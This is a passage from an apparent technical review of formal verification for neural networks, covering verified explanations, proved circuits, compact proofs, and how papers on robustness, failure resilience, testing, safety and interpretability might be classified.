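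| Dataset | Features in the reason, one at a time | Features in the reason, new method | Time, one at a time | Time, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit applications | 66% | 31% | 3,064 s | 216 s |
| Home equity loans | 55% | 21% | 2,991 s | 710 s |
| Heart disease | 25% | 19% | 921 s | 183 s |
| California house prices | 17% | 16% | 10 s | 50 s |

For a credit decision, removing features one at a time took about 50 minutes on average and left more than twice as many features as necessary.

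The other approach assumes the worst case for each component of the model separately, even if those worst cases need different values of the same feature. Interval arithmetic takes the same shortcut and has the same weakness. If we treat the two neurons of N as separate components and fix x2 at 0.5, the first outputs at least 0.9 and the second at most 1.1. The difference could then be −0.2, so the method would keep x1 in the explanation unnecessarily. On eight of the nine datasets, this approach was faster on average than removing features one at a time, but it gave the shortest explanations on only four of the nine.

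All of these datasets are tables of numbers and categories. For image classifiers, *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) introduces a faster algorithm and a looser definition of an explanation, which allows for features the verifier can't settle. The paper still describes the limits on network size as severe.

### Circuits with proved guarantees

Researchers who propose a circuit claim that some components of a network produce a behaviour and the rest don't matter much. They usually test this by patching, which means replacing the outputs of all components outside the circuit with other values, such as zero or an average. They then run a few sample inputs and check that the final output barely changes. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to prove it for every input in a continuous region:

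For every z in the region: |circuit(z) − network(z)| ≤ δ

Here δ is the difference they are willing to accept.

Suppose someone claims that the first neuron of N is a sufficient circuit, patches the second neuron with zero, and accepts a difference of up to 0.6. At (1, 0.5), the circuit outputs 1.5 and N outputs 1, so the circuit passes. At (1.3, 0.2), which is inside the smaller box from the first section, the circuit still outputs 1.5 but N outputs 0.4, so the claim is false. However, if the patch is 0.5, the value of the second neuron at the reference input, the same circuit passes because the difference is at most 0.6 everywhere in the box.

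Verifiers normally check one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues combine the full network and the circuit into one. They make a copy of the circuit, set the missing components to their patch values, and connect the copy to the same inputs as the full network. The combined network outputs both results, and Q limits the difference between them.

Because the choice of patch can decide whether a circuit passes, they also prove that some circuits work for every patch that could arise in the region. For this proof, the copy receives a fixed sample while the network's input varies over the region, and the missing components in the copy take whatever values they have in the network. In N, the second neuron ranges from 0 to 1.1 over the smaller box, so the circuit's output at (1, 0.5) lies between 0.4 and 1.5, within 0.6 of the correct value.

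### How small a circuit has to be

The full network always matches itself, so a circuit is only informative if it leaves something out. Hadad and colleagues define four degrees of minimality, where a faithful circuit is one that passes the chosen test:

| Degree | Meaning | Checks for n components |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is indispensable | About log n |
| Locally minimal | No single component can go | Up to about n² |
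| Subset-minimal | No group of components can go | n, if an extra condition holds |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | Exponentially many in the worst case |

Local and subset minimality can differ when components cancel out. For example, a network might compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, with one component for each term. For positive x, removing any one component changes the output, so the full network is locally minimal. But removing both ReLUs leaves the output unchanged, so the network is not subset-minimal.

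If adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, trying to remove each component once is enough for subset minimality. Hadad and colleagues prove that adding components never does this if one query covers both input changes and patches, the patches come from a region at least as large as the input region, and values that can occur in separate parts of the network can also occur together. The last requirement is strict, and even N doesn't meet it. In the smaller box, the first neuron can output 0.9 and the second can output 0, but not together, because the first outputs 0.9 only at (0.7, 0.2), where the second outputs 0.5.

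To find the smallest circuit, they look for blocking sets. A blocking set is a group of components from which every faithful circuit must contain at least one. The smallest selection with a member from every blocking set is the smallest circuit. Finding all the blocking sets would take too long, so the experiments used only those with up to three components, which still gives a lower limit on the circuit's size. Some circuits they found by removing components one at a time had exactly this size, which proves that no smaller ones exist.

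### Proved circuits against sampled circuits

Hadad and colleagues searched for at least 100 circuits in each of four image networks, basing each circuit on three test images. They compared checking those images with proving the result for a region around them. The circuits' components were neurons in the digit network and, in the other three, convolutional filters, which detect small patterns in an image.

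| Images | Components in the network | Average size of sampled circuits | Sampled circuits that hold in the whole region | Average size of proved circuits | Average time for a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| Small photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| Runway | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

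On every network, more than half of the sampled circuits failed, although each had passed on its own three images. The proved circuits all hold because the method removes a component only when the proof succeeds. They were not much larger than the sampled circuits, but each took minutes to compute instead of less than a second.

Three images are a weak test, so these results don't show that a careful sampling study would do as badly. The proved circuits also become less informative as the guarantee gets stronger, because they include more of the network. When the allowed change to each pixel of a digit rose from 0.01 to 0.05, they grew to an average of 28.8 of the 31 neurons. In the separate tests with varying patches, the proved circuits for small photographs contained about 66 of the 72 filters.

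The guarantee is also narrow for the classifiers, because it limits only how far the circuit's score for the correct label can differ from the network's. If another label's score rises enough in the circuit, the circuit can predict a different label from the network and still meet the guarantee.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that the search for a circuit returns the same result after a limited number of changes to the example data. This helps researchers who worry that slightly different data would have produced a different circuit. But the guarantee doesn't limit how far the circuit's output can differ from the network's.

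### Understanding that shortens a proof

Explanations can also help with the proof itself. Suppose someone has to prove that N accepts every input in the smaller box. Without an explanation, they might divide the box into thousands of pieces and check each one. Once they know that N accepts exactly when x2 and x1 + x2 are both positive, they only need to check the corner (0.7, 0.2), where both are smallest.

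In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used interpretability to prove lower limits on the accuracy of 151 small transformers they had trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The proofs cover all 16.8 million possible inputs, not just those near a given one.

They first worked out how the models operate. The attention mechanism gives much more weight to larger numbers, and the model then copies the number with the most weight. The order of the numbers hardly matters. They turned this knowledge into 102 ways of proving a limit on accuracy, including these:

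| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for combining bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof relies on attention computing a weighted average. It covers sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. If the model gets all the simple sequences related to a given sequence right, it must also get that sequence right. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the proved accuracy by less than five percentage points.

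The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because the explanation is incomplete. The models' calculations also contain many small values that look like noise. A proof has to cover the case where these combine in the worst possible way, even if they mostly cancel out in practice. When Gross and colleagues simplified three matrices with a small error in each, the worst-case error of the product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They suggest that future work could estimate typical errors instead, but the result would not be a strict proof.

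Later work shows that this method can also expose a bad explanation. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied networks with one hidden layer that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects. Two earlier papers had explained such networks with different algorithms, and both explanations had seemed plausible. Wu and colleagues tried to turn each explanation into a proof, but neither proof guaranteed a useful level of accuracy. They then found structure that both papers had missed, and their new explanation led to a proof that ran three times faster than trying every input. This proof guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they trained. For the other 55 per cent, the explanation may still be incomplete.

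*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) similarly criticizes an earlier account of networks that learn to add numbers the way hours add on a clock. That account described one part of the network by listing its output for every input, which is accurate but no shorter than the original calculation and gives little insight.

In all this work, people had to write a new proof for each type of network and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a substitute network that describes many layers with one shared set of features. The proof moves through the model layer by layer:

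error after a layer ≤ K · (error before the layer) + new error in the layer

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 in every layer, ten layers can multiply an early error by 1,024. Much of the new error comes from features that affect the same neuron, because the proof keeps only the strongest feature at each neuron. The researchers therefore trained crosscoders to reduce this overlap. Keeping only the strongest feature then preserved about 60 per cent of a layer's performance, up from 10 per cent. But the method gives no useful guarantee for a complete model, even though the main experiments used one with only 33 million parameters.

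### Can people use a proved explanation?

An explanation can be provably correct and still mean little to its reader. A sufficient reason for a decision about an image is a list of pixels that may be scattered across the picture. A proved circuit shows which parts of a network are enough to produce a behaviour, but not what those parts compute. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats finding a circuit and interpreting it as two separate phases, and the proofs by Hadad and colleagues cover only finding the circuit.

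Researchers commonly assume that smaller explanations are easier to understand. Hadad et al. and Refaeli et al. both use size as a measure of quality, but neither group tests whether its explanations help people predict a network's behaviour. Ladner and Althoff warn that a substitute can match a language model closely without having any feature for an unsafe behaviour, so an auditor would never see that behaviour.

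One reply is that proofs are meant to test explanations, not to replace interpretation. Wu and colleagues' study supports this, since trying to prove two plausible explanations revealed that both were incomplete. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) goes further and treats compact proofs as a measure of how accurate and simple an explanation is. By this measure, running a network on every input is accurate but explains nothing, because the proof is as long as possible. The measure is a reasonable test of whether an explanation captures the network's structure, but people can still find a short proof hard to understand. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs did not lead to qualitatively new insights.

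Another reply is that engineers can use some guarantees without fully understanding the network. If the pixels outside the runway are a sufficient reason for a taxiing aircraft's steering command, the network is probably relying on the wrong part of the picture. For N at (1, 0.5), the sufficient reason shows that an error of up to 0.6 in the sensor for x1 can't change the decision as long as x2 is correct. Zhang and Li wanted interpretability to provide this kind of prediction about what happens when something goes wrong, and here it comes from an explanation of a single decision.

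But it applies only to that one reading. To know how N treats other readings, an engineer needs a general rule, such as that N accepts when x2 and x1 + x2 are both positive. Compact proofs come closest to establishing such rules, but the useful ones so far are for one-layer networks trained on small mathematical puzzles.

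## Where do the five themes overlap?

The proof in the previous section that x2 alone is a sufficient reason for N's decision is both an explanation and a robustness result. Many papers also fit more than one theme, but Zhang and Li assigned each paper to only one, so some of their choices are open to dispute.

### Papers that could move

In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) take a region around an image in which a person would give every image the same label. They choose a set of changes, such as scratches or a different camera angle, and search the region for one that alters the network's decision. If there is none, they call the decision safe. They note that other researchers call this property pointwise robustness or local adversarial robustness. Zhang and Li put the paper under safety, although they describe the method as a search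 for "adversarial misclassifications".

Zhang and Li put two later papers from the same group under a different theme, robustness, although the 2018 survey by Huang and colleagues presents them as continuations of the original method. The papers show how small the steps of the search must be to miss nothing, and they speed it up with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique known from game-playing programs.

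Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, study networks in which nearly all weights and activations are 1 or −1. They translate such a network exactly into a logical formula. A SAT solver, a general program for such formulas, then looks for values that make the formula true. Any such values describe an adversarial example, and if none exist, the network is robust around the image being checked. Zhang and Li write that this paper verified robustness, but they also list it under safety.

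Other surveys treat both papers as work on adversarial examples. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) describes the method of Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues as reducing a robustness proof to a search for adversarial examples. *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019) discusses the two papers together.

Zhang and Li's most surprising choice is to put *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) under interpretability, among the papers that explain specific decisions. That paper introduced the term "adversarial examples", and their whole robustness theme is about the problem it described. Yet they cite it as an example of work that is not meaningful for safety assurance.

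Their choice is reasonable because half of the paper is about what neurons mean. Szegedy and colleagues collected the images that most strongly activate a single neuron and compared them with those that most strongly activate a random mixture of neurons. Both sets were equally easy to describe, so single neurons did not seem to have a special meaning. The other half is about adversarial examples and how often they also fool other networks. In one test, adversarial digits made for one network fooled a smaller one 20.3 per cent of the time, while digits with stronger random noise never fooled either network.

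Later interpretability researchers also worked on both topics. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports that some individual neurons match concepts such as trees, and explains adversarial attacks as attacks on the neurons that matter most for a label. But Zhang and Li meant to sort papers by their major contribution, and for a review of verification, the earlier paper's major contribution is surely the discovery of adversarial examples.

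*DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) is harder to place in one theme. It either proves that certain regions contain no adversarial examples or finds one. Zhang and Li put it in the robustness theme, in the group on detecting adversarial examples. By their description, the other five papers in that group mainly look for adversarial examples already in a dataset. *DeepSafe* has more in common with Reluplex, the verifier it uses for its proofs, and the two papers share two authors. But Zhang and Li put Reluplex in the safety theme. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks and defences, puts both papers under network verification.

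There are two consistent ways to sort these papers. Sorting by the property studied moves the papers by Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, by Narodytska and colleagues, and by Szegedy and colleagues to robustness. Putting formal proofs under safety moves *DeepSafe* there, along with the later paper from Huang and Kwiatkowska's group that has "provable guarantees" in its title.

| Theme | Zhang and Li's count | Sorted by property | Proofs under safety |
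|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 17 | 20 | 15 |
| Failure resilience | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Test completeness | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Safety of learned control | 13 | 11 | 15 |
| Interpretability | 31 | 30 | 31 |

Sorting by property fits the review better because Zhang and Li wanted to classify papers by aim, not technique. Robustness then has almost twice as many papers as safety, whereas the other rule gives them the same number. Readers therefore can't conclude much from the difference between 17 and 13.

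### Robustness and safety

The word "safety" has two meanings, which causes part of the confusion. In formal methods, a safety property is any requirement that a specified bad event never happens. Local robustness fits this definition if the bad event is a changed label. Dreossi and colleagues describe robustness in the same terms as other verification problems, with the network as the system, the attacker as its environment and robustness as the specification. In safety engineering, safety means that a system does not cause unacceptable harm, and a changed label may or may not cause such harm.

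Authors often switch between the words "safety" and "robustness". Gopinath and colleagues call a region "safe" if the network is robust in it, and *Reluplex* (2017) calls adversarial robustness "a safety consideration". Dreossi and colleagues complain that there is "no consensus on what constitutes robustness to adversarial attacks".

The definitions in the two disputed papers show that a property's name can be a poor guide to what it requires. Narodytska and colleagues' definition of robustness requires the network to give the true label to every image in the region. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues' definition of safety is less strict in this respect. It only requires the label to stay the same, so a decision that is wrong throughout the region can be safe but not robust.

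Robustness can also be stricter than safety requires. Gopinath and colleagues give the example of a car recognising traffic lights, where mistaking green for red or red for green could be dangerous, but mistaking green for yellow may be tolerable. They therefore propose targeted robustness, which requires only that no input in a region gets one particular wrong label.

To find suitable regions, they group inputs with known labels by similarity and keep splitting the groups until every input in a group has the same label. They then check each region against one wrong label at a time, so an engineer can accept a network that never confuses green with red, even if the proof for yellow fails.

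This brings robustness closer to safety, but a robustness proof is still only a proxy for safety until someone works out which wrong labels could cause an accident. That depends on the road and the other drivers.

Robustness is still a useful stand-in for safety, especially when a robustness check fails. If a change that no person would notice makes a car ignore a stop sign, the car has a safety problem, whatever else engineers have proved about it. A proof of robustness is weaker evidence about safety, because the car may still brake too late.

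### Robustness and failure resilience

*On The Robustness of a Neural Network* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2017) studies what happens when neurons stop working, for example on a chip where each neuron is a separate piece of hardware. Zhang and Li put the paper under failure resilience, which fits its content, although its title suggests robustness.

Engineers used the word "robustness" when discussing faulty networks long before anyone wrote about adversarial examples. *When Neurons Fail* (2017), a related report, cites a 1993 paper called "Robustness in multilayer perceptrons" among its sources on faults.

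For a network with one hidden layer, El Mhamdi and colleagues prove a limit on the average effect of crashed neurons:

average change in output ≤ number of crashed neurons × C × w

C is the largest output a neuron can produce, and w is the average size of the weights that connect the neurons to the output. On the smaller box from the first section, C is 2.1 for N and w is 1, so the limit for one crash is 2.1. At (1, 0.5), the output changes by 1.5 if the first neuron crashes and by 0.5 if the second does, so the true average change there is 1.

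The limit is loose, but it requires no tests. El Mhamdi and colleagues took about two months to test every combination of up to five crashed neurons in a 48-neuron network on 60,000 images. They also consider a chip with 150 neurons that might lose 50 of them in space, which could happen in about 2 × 10⁴⁰ ways.

In deeper networks, an error from a crashed neuron passes through the remaining layers, and each layer's weights and activation functions can magnify it. A small change to the input can grow in the same way. Proofs of robustness and failure resilience therefore differ only in whether the change starts at the input or at a neuron.

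One proof can cover both hardware errors and input changes. At (1, 0.5), the hidden neurons of N output 1.5 and 0.5. If each value changes by at most 0.45, the first is still larger and N still accepts. This covers any hardware error that shifts each value by up to 0.45. It also covers every input within 0.225 of (1, 0.5), because changing each input number by up to that much changes each hidden value by at most 0.45. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues define their property for regions of hidden values as well as regions of inputs, so their definition could cover some hardware errors, although they didn't design it for that.

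The difference between robustness and failure resilience matters more to engineers, who can run the same input again on a healthy computer. If the mistake disappears, a fault caused it, and checksums or spare hardware may help. If the mistake remains, the network gets the input wrong, and more reliable hardware won't change that. Engineers also usually want to know how often random faults cause a failure, whereas robustness researchers normally assume an attacker who picks the worst input. This distinction is less clear when attackers flip bits on purpose.

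Some of the papers under failure resilience, such as Daftry and colleagues' study of flying robots, don't belong there by the healthy-computer test. Zhang and Li also include a method that finds errors in a car's detections by checking whether the detections are consistent over time and between two cameras. A healthy computer would repeat most of these mistakes. But the papers don't fit neatly under robustness either, because nobody has altered the images, and the images may have nothing wrong with them. These papers are about a network's ordinary mistakes, which none of the five themes clearly covers.

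### Testing and proof

An exhaustive test is also a proof, although testing and proof are usually easy to tell apart. Digital images have a finite number of brightness values, so any region around an image contains a finite number of images. Running the network on all of them and finding no mistake proves that it makes none in that region. Bak and Tran used this idea when they rounded the inputs of the ACAS Xu networks.

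There are usually far too many possible inputs to check them all. If each of the 784 pixels in a digit image can get one level brighter or darker or stay the same, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10³⁷⁴. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues call searching all the possibilities "exhaustive, albeit impractical", so they search only the changes they have chosen. The search works like a test if it finds a mistake, and if it finishes without finding one, it proves that none of those changes causes a mistake.

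Two papers disagree about how large a network this method can handle. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* calls it scalable because it worked on networks with over 100 million parameters, but *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* reports that it suits only small networks in practice. Both could be right, since the computation needed depends on the size of the network and on how many changes the search has to try.

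The results of a proof are also easy to confuse with those of an attack. Narodytska and colleagues report that, for up to 95 per cent of the digit images they considered, their method either found an adversarial example or proved that there was none. *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* reports this as finding adversarial examples for up to 95 per cent of the images, which mistakes the verifier's success rate for the network's failure rate.

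Testing therefore counts as verification in the broad sense, but in the narrow sense only when it covers every case. This doesn't settle where test completeness belongs, because that theme concerns how much the tests cover. Several of its papers are also about finding mistakes. Dreossi and colleagues describe the testing tool DeepXplore in the same framework as Reluplex because both look for inputs that make a network fail. Zhang and Li include a method by Raj and colleagues that finds counterexamples faster, although they note that it doesn't guarantee test completeness.

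It would be more consistent to treat the search for failing inputs as work on robustness or safety, depending on the kind of failure. Only measuring how complete the tests are is a separate subject.

### Understanding and guarantees

Interpretability is often a means to one of the other goals. People can use an explanation to find a bug, write a better specification or shorten a proof. In their conclusion, Zhang and Li say they plan to explain why one network is more robust than another.

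Understanding a network can make its faults easier to find, but it doesn't make the network safe. For example, we know that N accepts an input exactly when x2 and x1 + x2 are both positive. This rule makes it easy to see that N breaks the specification that it must accept every input within 0.6 of (1, 0.5).

Interpretability is arguably a goal of its own because some people need the explanation itself. After a crash, investigators have to find out why the car didn't brake, and they can't learn that from a proof that it brakes in other situations. A pilot may need to know why a system recommends a turn before deciding whether to follow the recommendation.

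If the purpose of interpretability is to predict behaviour, as Zhang and Li suggest, it is less distinct from the other themes, because a verifier can also be used to predict behaviour. If we prove that N accepts every input in a box, we can predict N's decision on any of those inputs, even if nobody understands how N works.

Even the guarantees that come with sufficient reasons and proved circuits show only that an explanation is accurate. They don't show that the behaviour it describes is acceptable, since a sufficient reason can accurately explain a wrong decision.

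### One query for all five themes

The standard verification question can be useful in every theme. Let P be the smaller box again, with x1 from 0.7 to 1.3 and x2 from 0.2 to 0.8, and let Q be the condition that N accepts. The proof in the first section showed that this specification holds. Researchers in each theme can use that result:

- For robustness, it means that nobody can reverse the decision at (1, 0.5) by changing each input number by up to 0.3.
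- For failure resilience, it means that a memory error in the stored inputs is harmless if both numbers stay inside the box.
- For test completeness, it means that no test in the box can make the second neuron the largest in its layer, because N would then reject. A tester who uses top-1 coverage can stop looking for such a test there.
- For safety, suppose that N applies a brake when it accepts, and that engineers have shown that the inputs are always in the box when an obstacle is near. Then N always brakes near an obstacle.
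- For interpretability, it means that the empty set is a sufficient reason. N accepts even if neither input is fixed.

This proof fully establishes N's robustness on the box, but it is nearly useless for interpretability because it contains nothing about either input or how N uses them.

Engineers also need different evidence for each theme to make the result useful. They have to measure the sensor's noise for the robustness claim and study likely memory errors for the resilience claim. For the safety claim, they need a model of the vehicle and have to use it to show that the vehicle stops in time once N brakes.

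Other queries also connect the themes. Narodytska and colleagues show how to check whether two networks give the same label for every input. They suggest using this check after someone compresses a network or an attacker corrupts it, which makes it relevant to failure resilience. Hadad and colleagues similarly compare a network with a circuit meant to explain it. Ladner and colleagues report that the specification language VNN-LIB 2.0 lets one property refer to several networks, and that the tool NNV can handle altered inputs, altered weights and control loops.

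Researchers in different themes can share tools, so a faster verifier may help all of them. The themes are still separate subjects, just as checking computer chips and planning timetables are separate fields even though both use SAT solvers. Much of the research on the five themes doesn't use a verifier at all. Fault injection gives a failure rate, coverage criteria give a score for a set of tests, and only a study with people can show whether an explanation helps them.

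### Different kinds of results

The table compares what researchers in each theme change, what they judge, and what they can tell other people:

| Theme | What varies | What researchers judge | Typical evidence | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | The input, within stated limits | The network's decision | A proof, a counterexample or a statistical bound | Developers who choose or retrain a network |
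| Failure resilience | Weights, calculations, or the hardware and software around the network | The network as it runs on a real machine | A failure rate or, less often, a proof | Chip designers and system engineers |
| Test completeness | The choice of tests | The set of tests | A coverage score and a list of gaps | Testers who decide what to try next |
| Safety of learned control | The starting state and the surroundings, within a model | The whole control loop | A proof or a sequence of events that ends in danger | System engineers and safety assessors |
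| Interpretability | The inputs or neurons that researchers change or leave out | The explanation and what people learn from it | An explanation, sometimes with a proof that it is accurate | Developers, auditors and accident investigators |

Robustness, failure resilience and safety concern how a network or system behaves, while test completeness concerns the tests and interpretability concerns what people understand. A tester can raise the coverage score by adding tests, and an engineer can learn how a network works, without changing the network's behaviour. Good results in test completeness and interpretability therefore show that a manufacturer examined the network carefully, but the manufacturer must still report what it found about the network's behaviour.

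The three themes about behaviour also overlap, because robustness and resilience are about the cause of a problem, such as an altered image or a flipped bit, while safety is about the outcome. If a flipped bit makes a car leave its lane, the car has failed in both resilience and safety. The study of the driving program openpilot examined both, since the researchers first identified dangerous situations and then injected faults that could lead to them. Zhang and Li put it under failure resilience, but it would fit just as well under safety.

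## Do other ways of dividing the field work better?

Zhang and Li sorted papers by aim, so some papers fit well under two themes. Other authors have sorted much of the same research by technique, by the property studied, or by what someone needs to know before trusting a system.

### Sorting by technique

Taylor, Darrah and Moats (2003), in *Verification and validation of neural networks*, wrote about networks in NASA's flight controllers and in nuclear engineering. Zhang and Li list the five techniques they used as categories:

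- automated testing and the generation of test data
- run-time monitoring
- formal methods
- cross validation
- visualization

In cross validation, developers divide the data into parts and, for each part, train a network on the others and test it on that part. This checks a training procedure more than any single network, and it has no clear place in the five themes. Monitoring mattered to Taylor and colleagues because some of their networks kept learning during operation, so a proof completed before take-off might no longer apply an hour later.

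Liu and colleagues cover only algorithms that produce proofs, and they sort these by the ideas behind them. Each idea can show that the two-neuron network N accepts everything in the smaller box from the first section:

- Reachability methods compute the set of possible outputs. For N, this set runs from 0.4 to 1.6, so every output is positive.
- Optimization methods treat the network as a list of constraints and look for the worst output those constraints allow, which is 0.4.
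- Search methods look for a counterexample, usually by dividing the problem into cases, and use reachability or optimization to guide them.

Reluplex combines search with optimization, while CROWN combines search with reachability. For each method, Liu and colleagues also list the activation functions and input region shapes it can handle, and whether it is complete. Someone with a particular network can use this list to rule out unsuitable methods. But their scheme leaves out testing, control loops, training methods and rounding errors, so it covers only a small part of what the five themes cover.

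A more recent review, *A Literature Review on Verification and Abstraction of Neural Networks* (Kanav, Křetínský and Rieder, 2025), selects papers by where they were published. It covers ten years of work from well-known formal verification conferences. Abstraction here means replacing a network with a simpler one that is easier to verify. Selecting by conference is easy, but what gets included depends on where researchers like to publish. For example, this method leaves out the testing tool DeepXplore because the paper appeared at a conference on operating systems.

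### Separating problems from solutions

Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019), in *Safely Entering the Deep*, reviewed work on machine learning in autonomous physical systems, and they first tried to reuse existing categories. For problems, they took a well-known list of five AI safety challenges, which includes harmful side effects and systems that game their reward. For solutions, they took four general safety strategies, such as building in safety margins and making systems fail safely. Neither list covered the papers they had found, so they made two of their own:

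| Challenges | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Very large input spaces | Formal methods |
| Robustness | Control theory |
| Adversarial attacks | Probabilistic methods |
| Lack of transparency | Test case design |
| Combining learned and conventional parts | Process guidelines |
| Specifying requirements | |
| Specifying tests | |

With two lists, a paper can have one label for its aim and another for its technique. Zhang and Li had to choose between aim and technique, so their safety theme includes proofs of robustness.

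Borg and colleagues also separate robustness from adversarial attacks. In their workshops, Swedish carmakers discussed a camera system that detects animals on the road. The participants wanted it to work at dusk, in rain and in sun glare, without missing animals or braking unnecessarily. None of these requirements involves an attacker, yet all four groups of papers in Zhang and Li's robustness theme are about adversarial examples.

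### Sorting by what a certifier needs

Huang and colleagues reviewed 202 papers and organised them around a simple formula:

Trustworthiness = Certification + Explanation

Certification happens before a product goes into use, when its manufacturer has to show an authority that the product behaves correctly. Explanation happens whenever someone needs it during the product's life, for example after an accident. Verification and testing support certification, and interpretability supports explanation.

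Their fourth topic, adversarial attack and defence, doesn't fit the formula neatly. Huang and colleagues include these techniques because they offer useful insights for certification, but say they can't certify a network directly because they give no clear evidence of assurance. That is true of failed attacks and unproven defences, but a successful attack is conclusive evidence against a network. The input (1, −0.1) is enough to refuse N a certificate if N has to accept everything within 0.6 of (1, 0.5).

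Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, looked for research that could help to certify learned systems, mainly in transport. They selected 217 papers published between 2015 and September 2020 and sorted them into six categories:

- **Robustness:** how a model copes with inputs unlike its training data, including adversarial examples
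- **Uncertainty:** whether a model can recognise that it doesn't know the answer
- **Explainability:** how people can understand a model's decisions
- **Verification:** both formal proofs and testing
- **Safe reinforcement learning:** how systems that learn by trial and error can avoid dangerous actions
- **Direct certification:** complete procedures for certifying a learned system

Only 14 of the 217 papers, about 6 per cent, propose a way to certify a system directly. The rest deal with obstacles to certification, and Tambon and colleagues complain that researchers mostly study these separately.

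The categories in these other divisions overlap at least as much as the five themes do, because they mix different kinds of things. Robustness is a property, verification is an activity, and reinforcement learning is a way of training. A proof that a network is locally robust could go under robustness or verification. If the network learned to steer by trial and error, the proof could also go under safe reinforcement learning.

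Tambon and colleagues deliberately leave out hardware faults because the learned system is not necessarily their root cause. Huang and colleagues' four topics don't include them either. This is a serious omission for a car maker, since a flipped bit can cause the same accident as a badly trained network. The five themes are better in this respect.

### Sorting by property

Seshia and colleagues classify the properties that people may want to specify, whatever method they use to check them:

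| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| System-level | The car always keeps a safe distance |
| Robustness | Small changes to an image don't change its label |
| Input-output relations | If the inputs are in one region, the outputs are in another |
| Semantic invariance | Moving a car within the picture doesn't affect whether the network detects it |
| Monotonicity | A higher income never turns a loan approval into a rejection |
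| Fairness | A sensitive attribute doesn't influence the decision |
| Distributional assumptions | Inputs in use resemble the training data |
| Coverage | The tests activate certain neurons |
| Temporal | A network with memory responds to an event in time |
| Learning algorithms | The training program does its calculations correctly |

They say these classes are "not strict partitions" and that some properties belong to several. This overlap causes less trouble than overlap between themes, since nobody has to count the papers in each class.

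A monotonicity specification has to state whether it applies to the output or to the decision, because a network can satisfy one version and not the other. If we raise x2 in N and leave x1 alone, the first sum rises and the second falls, so the output never decreases and is monotone in x2. The output isn't monotone in x1, because it falls from 0 at (−0.5, −0.5) to −0.5 at (0, −0.5). But N rejects both inputs, and raising x1 never turns an acceptance into a rejection, so the decision is monotone in x1.

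Fairness has several definitions, which can conflict. Suppose N decides on loans, x1 is 1 for one group of applicants and −1 for another, and x2 measures how likely an applicant is to repay. N accepts (1, 0.5) and rejects (−1, 0.5), although the two applicants differ only in their group. The proof that N is robust within 0.45 of (1, 0.5) doesn't reveal this because it doesn't cover the second applicant, whose x1 differs by 2.

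Demographic parity instead requires N to accept the same share of each group. N accepts members of the first group if x2 is above 0, and members of the second if x2 is above 1. If x2 is spread evenly from −2 to 2 in both groups, N accepts half of the first group and a quarter of the second. But if x2 has the same distribution in both groups and nobody's x2 lies between 0 and 1, N accepts equal shares and satisfies demographic parity, even though its thresholds still differ. Checking demographic parity therefore requires information about who applies, whereas comparing two otherwise identical applicants requires only N.

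Most work still concerns one row of the table. Vorobyov and Ilyushin call local robustness the most widely studied property. According to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), which describes a tool that connects specifications to different verifiers, researchers have proposed higher-level properties such as fairness, but the field still focuses on robustness. One exception is FairNNV, cited by Tumlin and colleagues, a version of the tool NNV that certifies fairness. Bollig also mentions fairness as a property that people can formalise even when they can't define the network's whole task.

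### Sorting by logical form

Seshia and colleagues also divide properties by how many runs of a system it takes to show a violation. One run is enough for a trace property, such as "N accepts every input in this box", which a single rejected input disproves. A hyperproperty, such as monotonicity, concerns several runs together. To show that N is not monotone in x1, we needed two inputs and their outputs.

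This affects which tools can check a property. Many verifiers handle only the standard question from the first section, which concerns one input at a time. Ren and colleagues still define a specification this way in 2026. Local robustness fits this form because the reference input and its label are fixed in advance, but global robustness and monotonicity don't fit directly because they compare two inputs that can both vary.

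Version 1.0 of the specification language VNN-LIB was also limited to one network with one input and one output. Researchers got around this by merging copies of a network into a single larger file, but the verifier could then no longer reuse results from one copy when analysing the other. The verified file also differed from the one that would run in the product.

*VNN-LIB 2.0* removes the limit. A query in the new language declares one or more networks and then lists conditions on their inputs and outputs. The verifier looks for inputs that meet all the conditions at once. People therefore write down what a violation would look like, and the property holds if the verifier proves that no such inputs exist. To check whether N is monotone in x2, the query declares N and a copy of it, with inputs x and x′, and lists these conditions:

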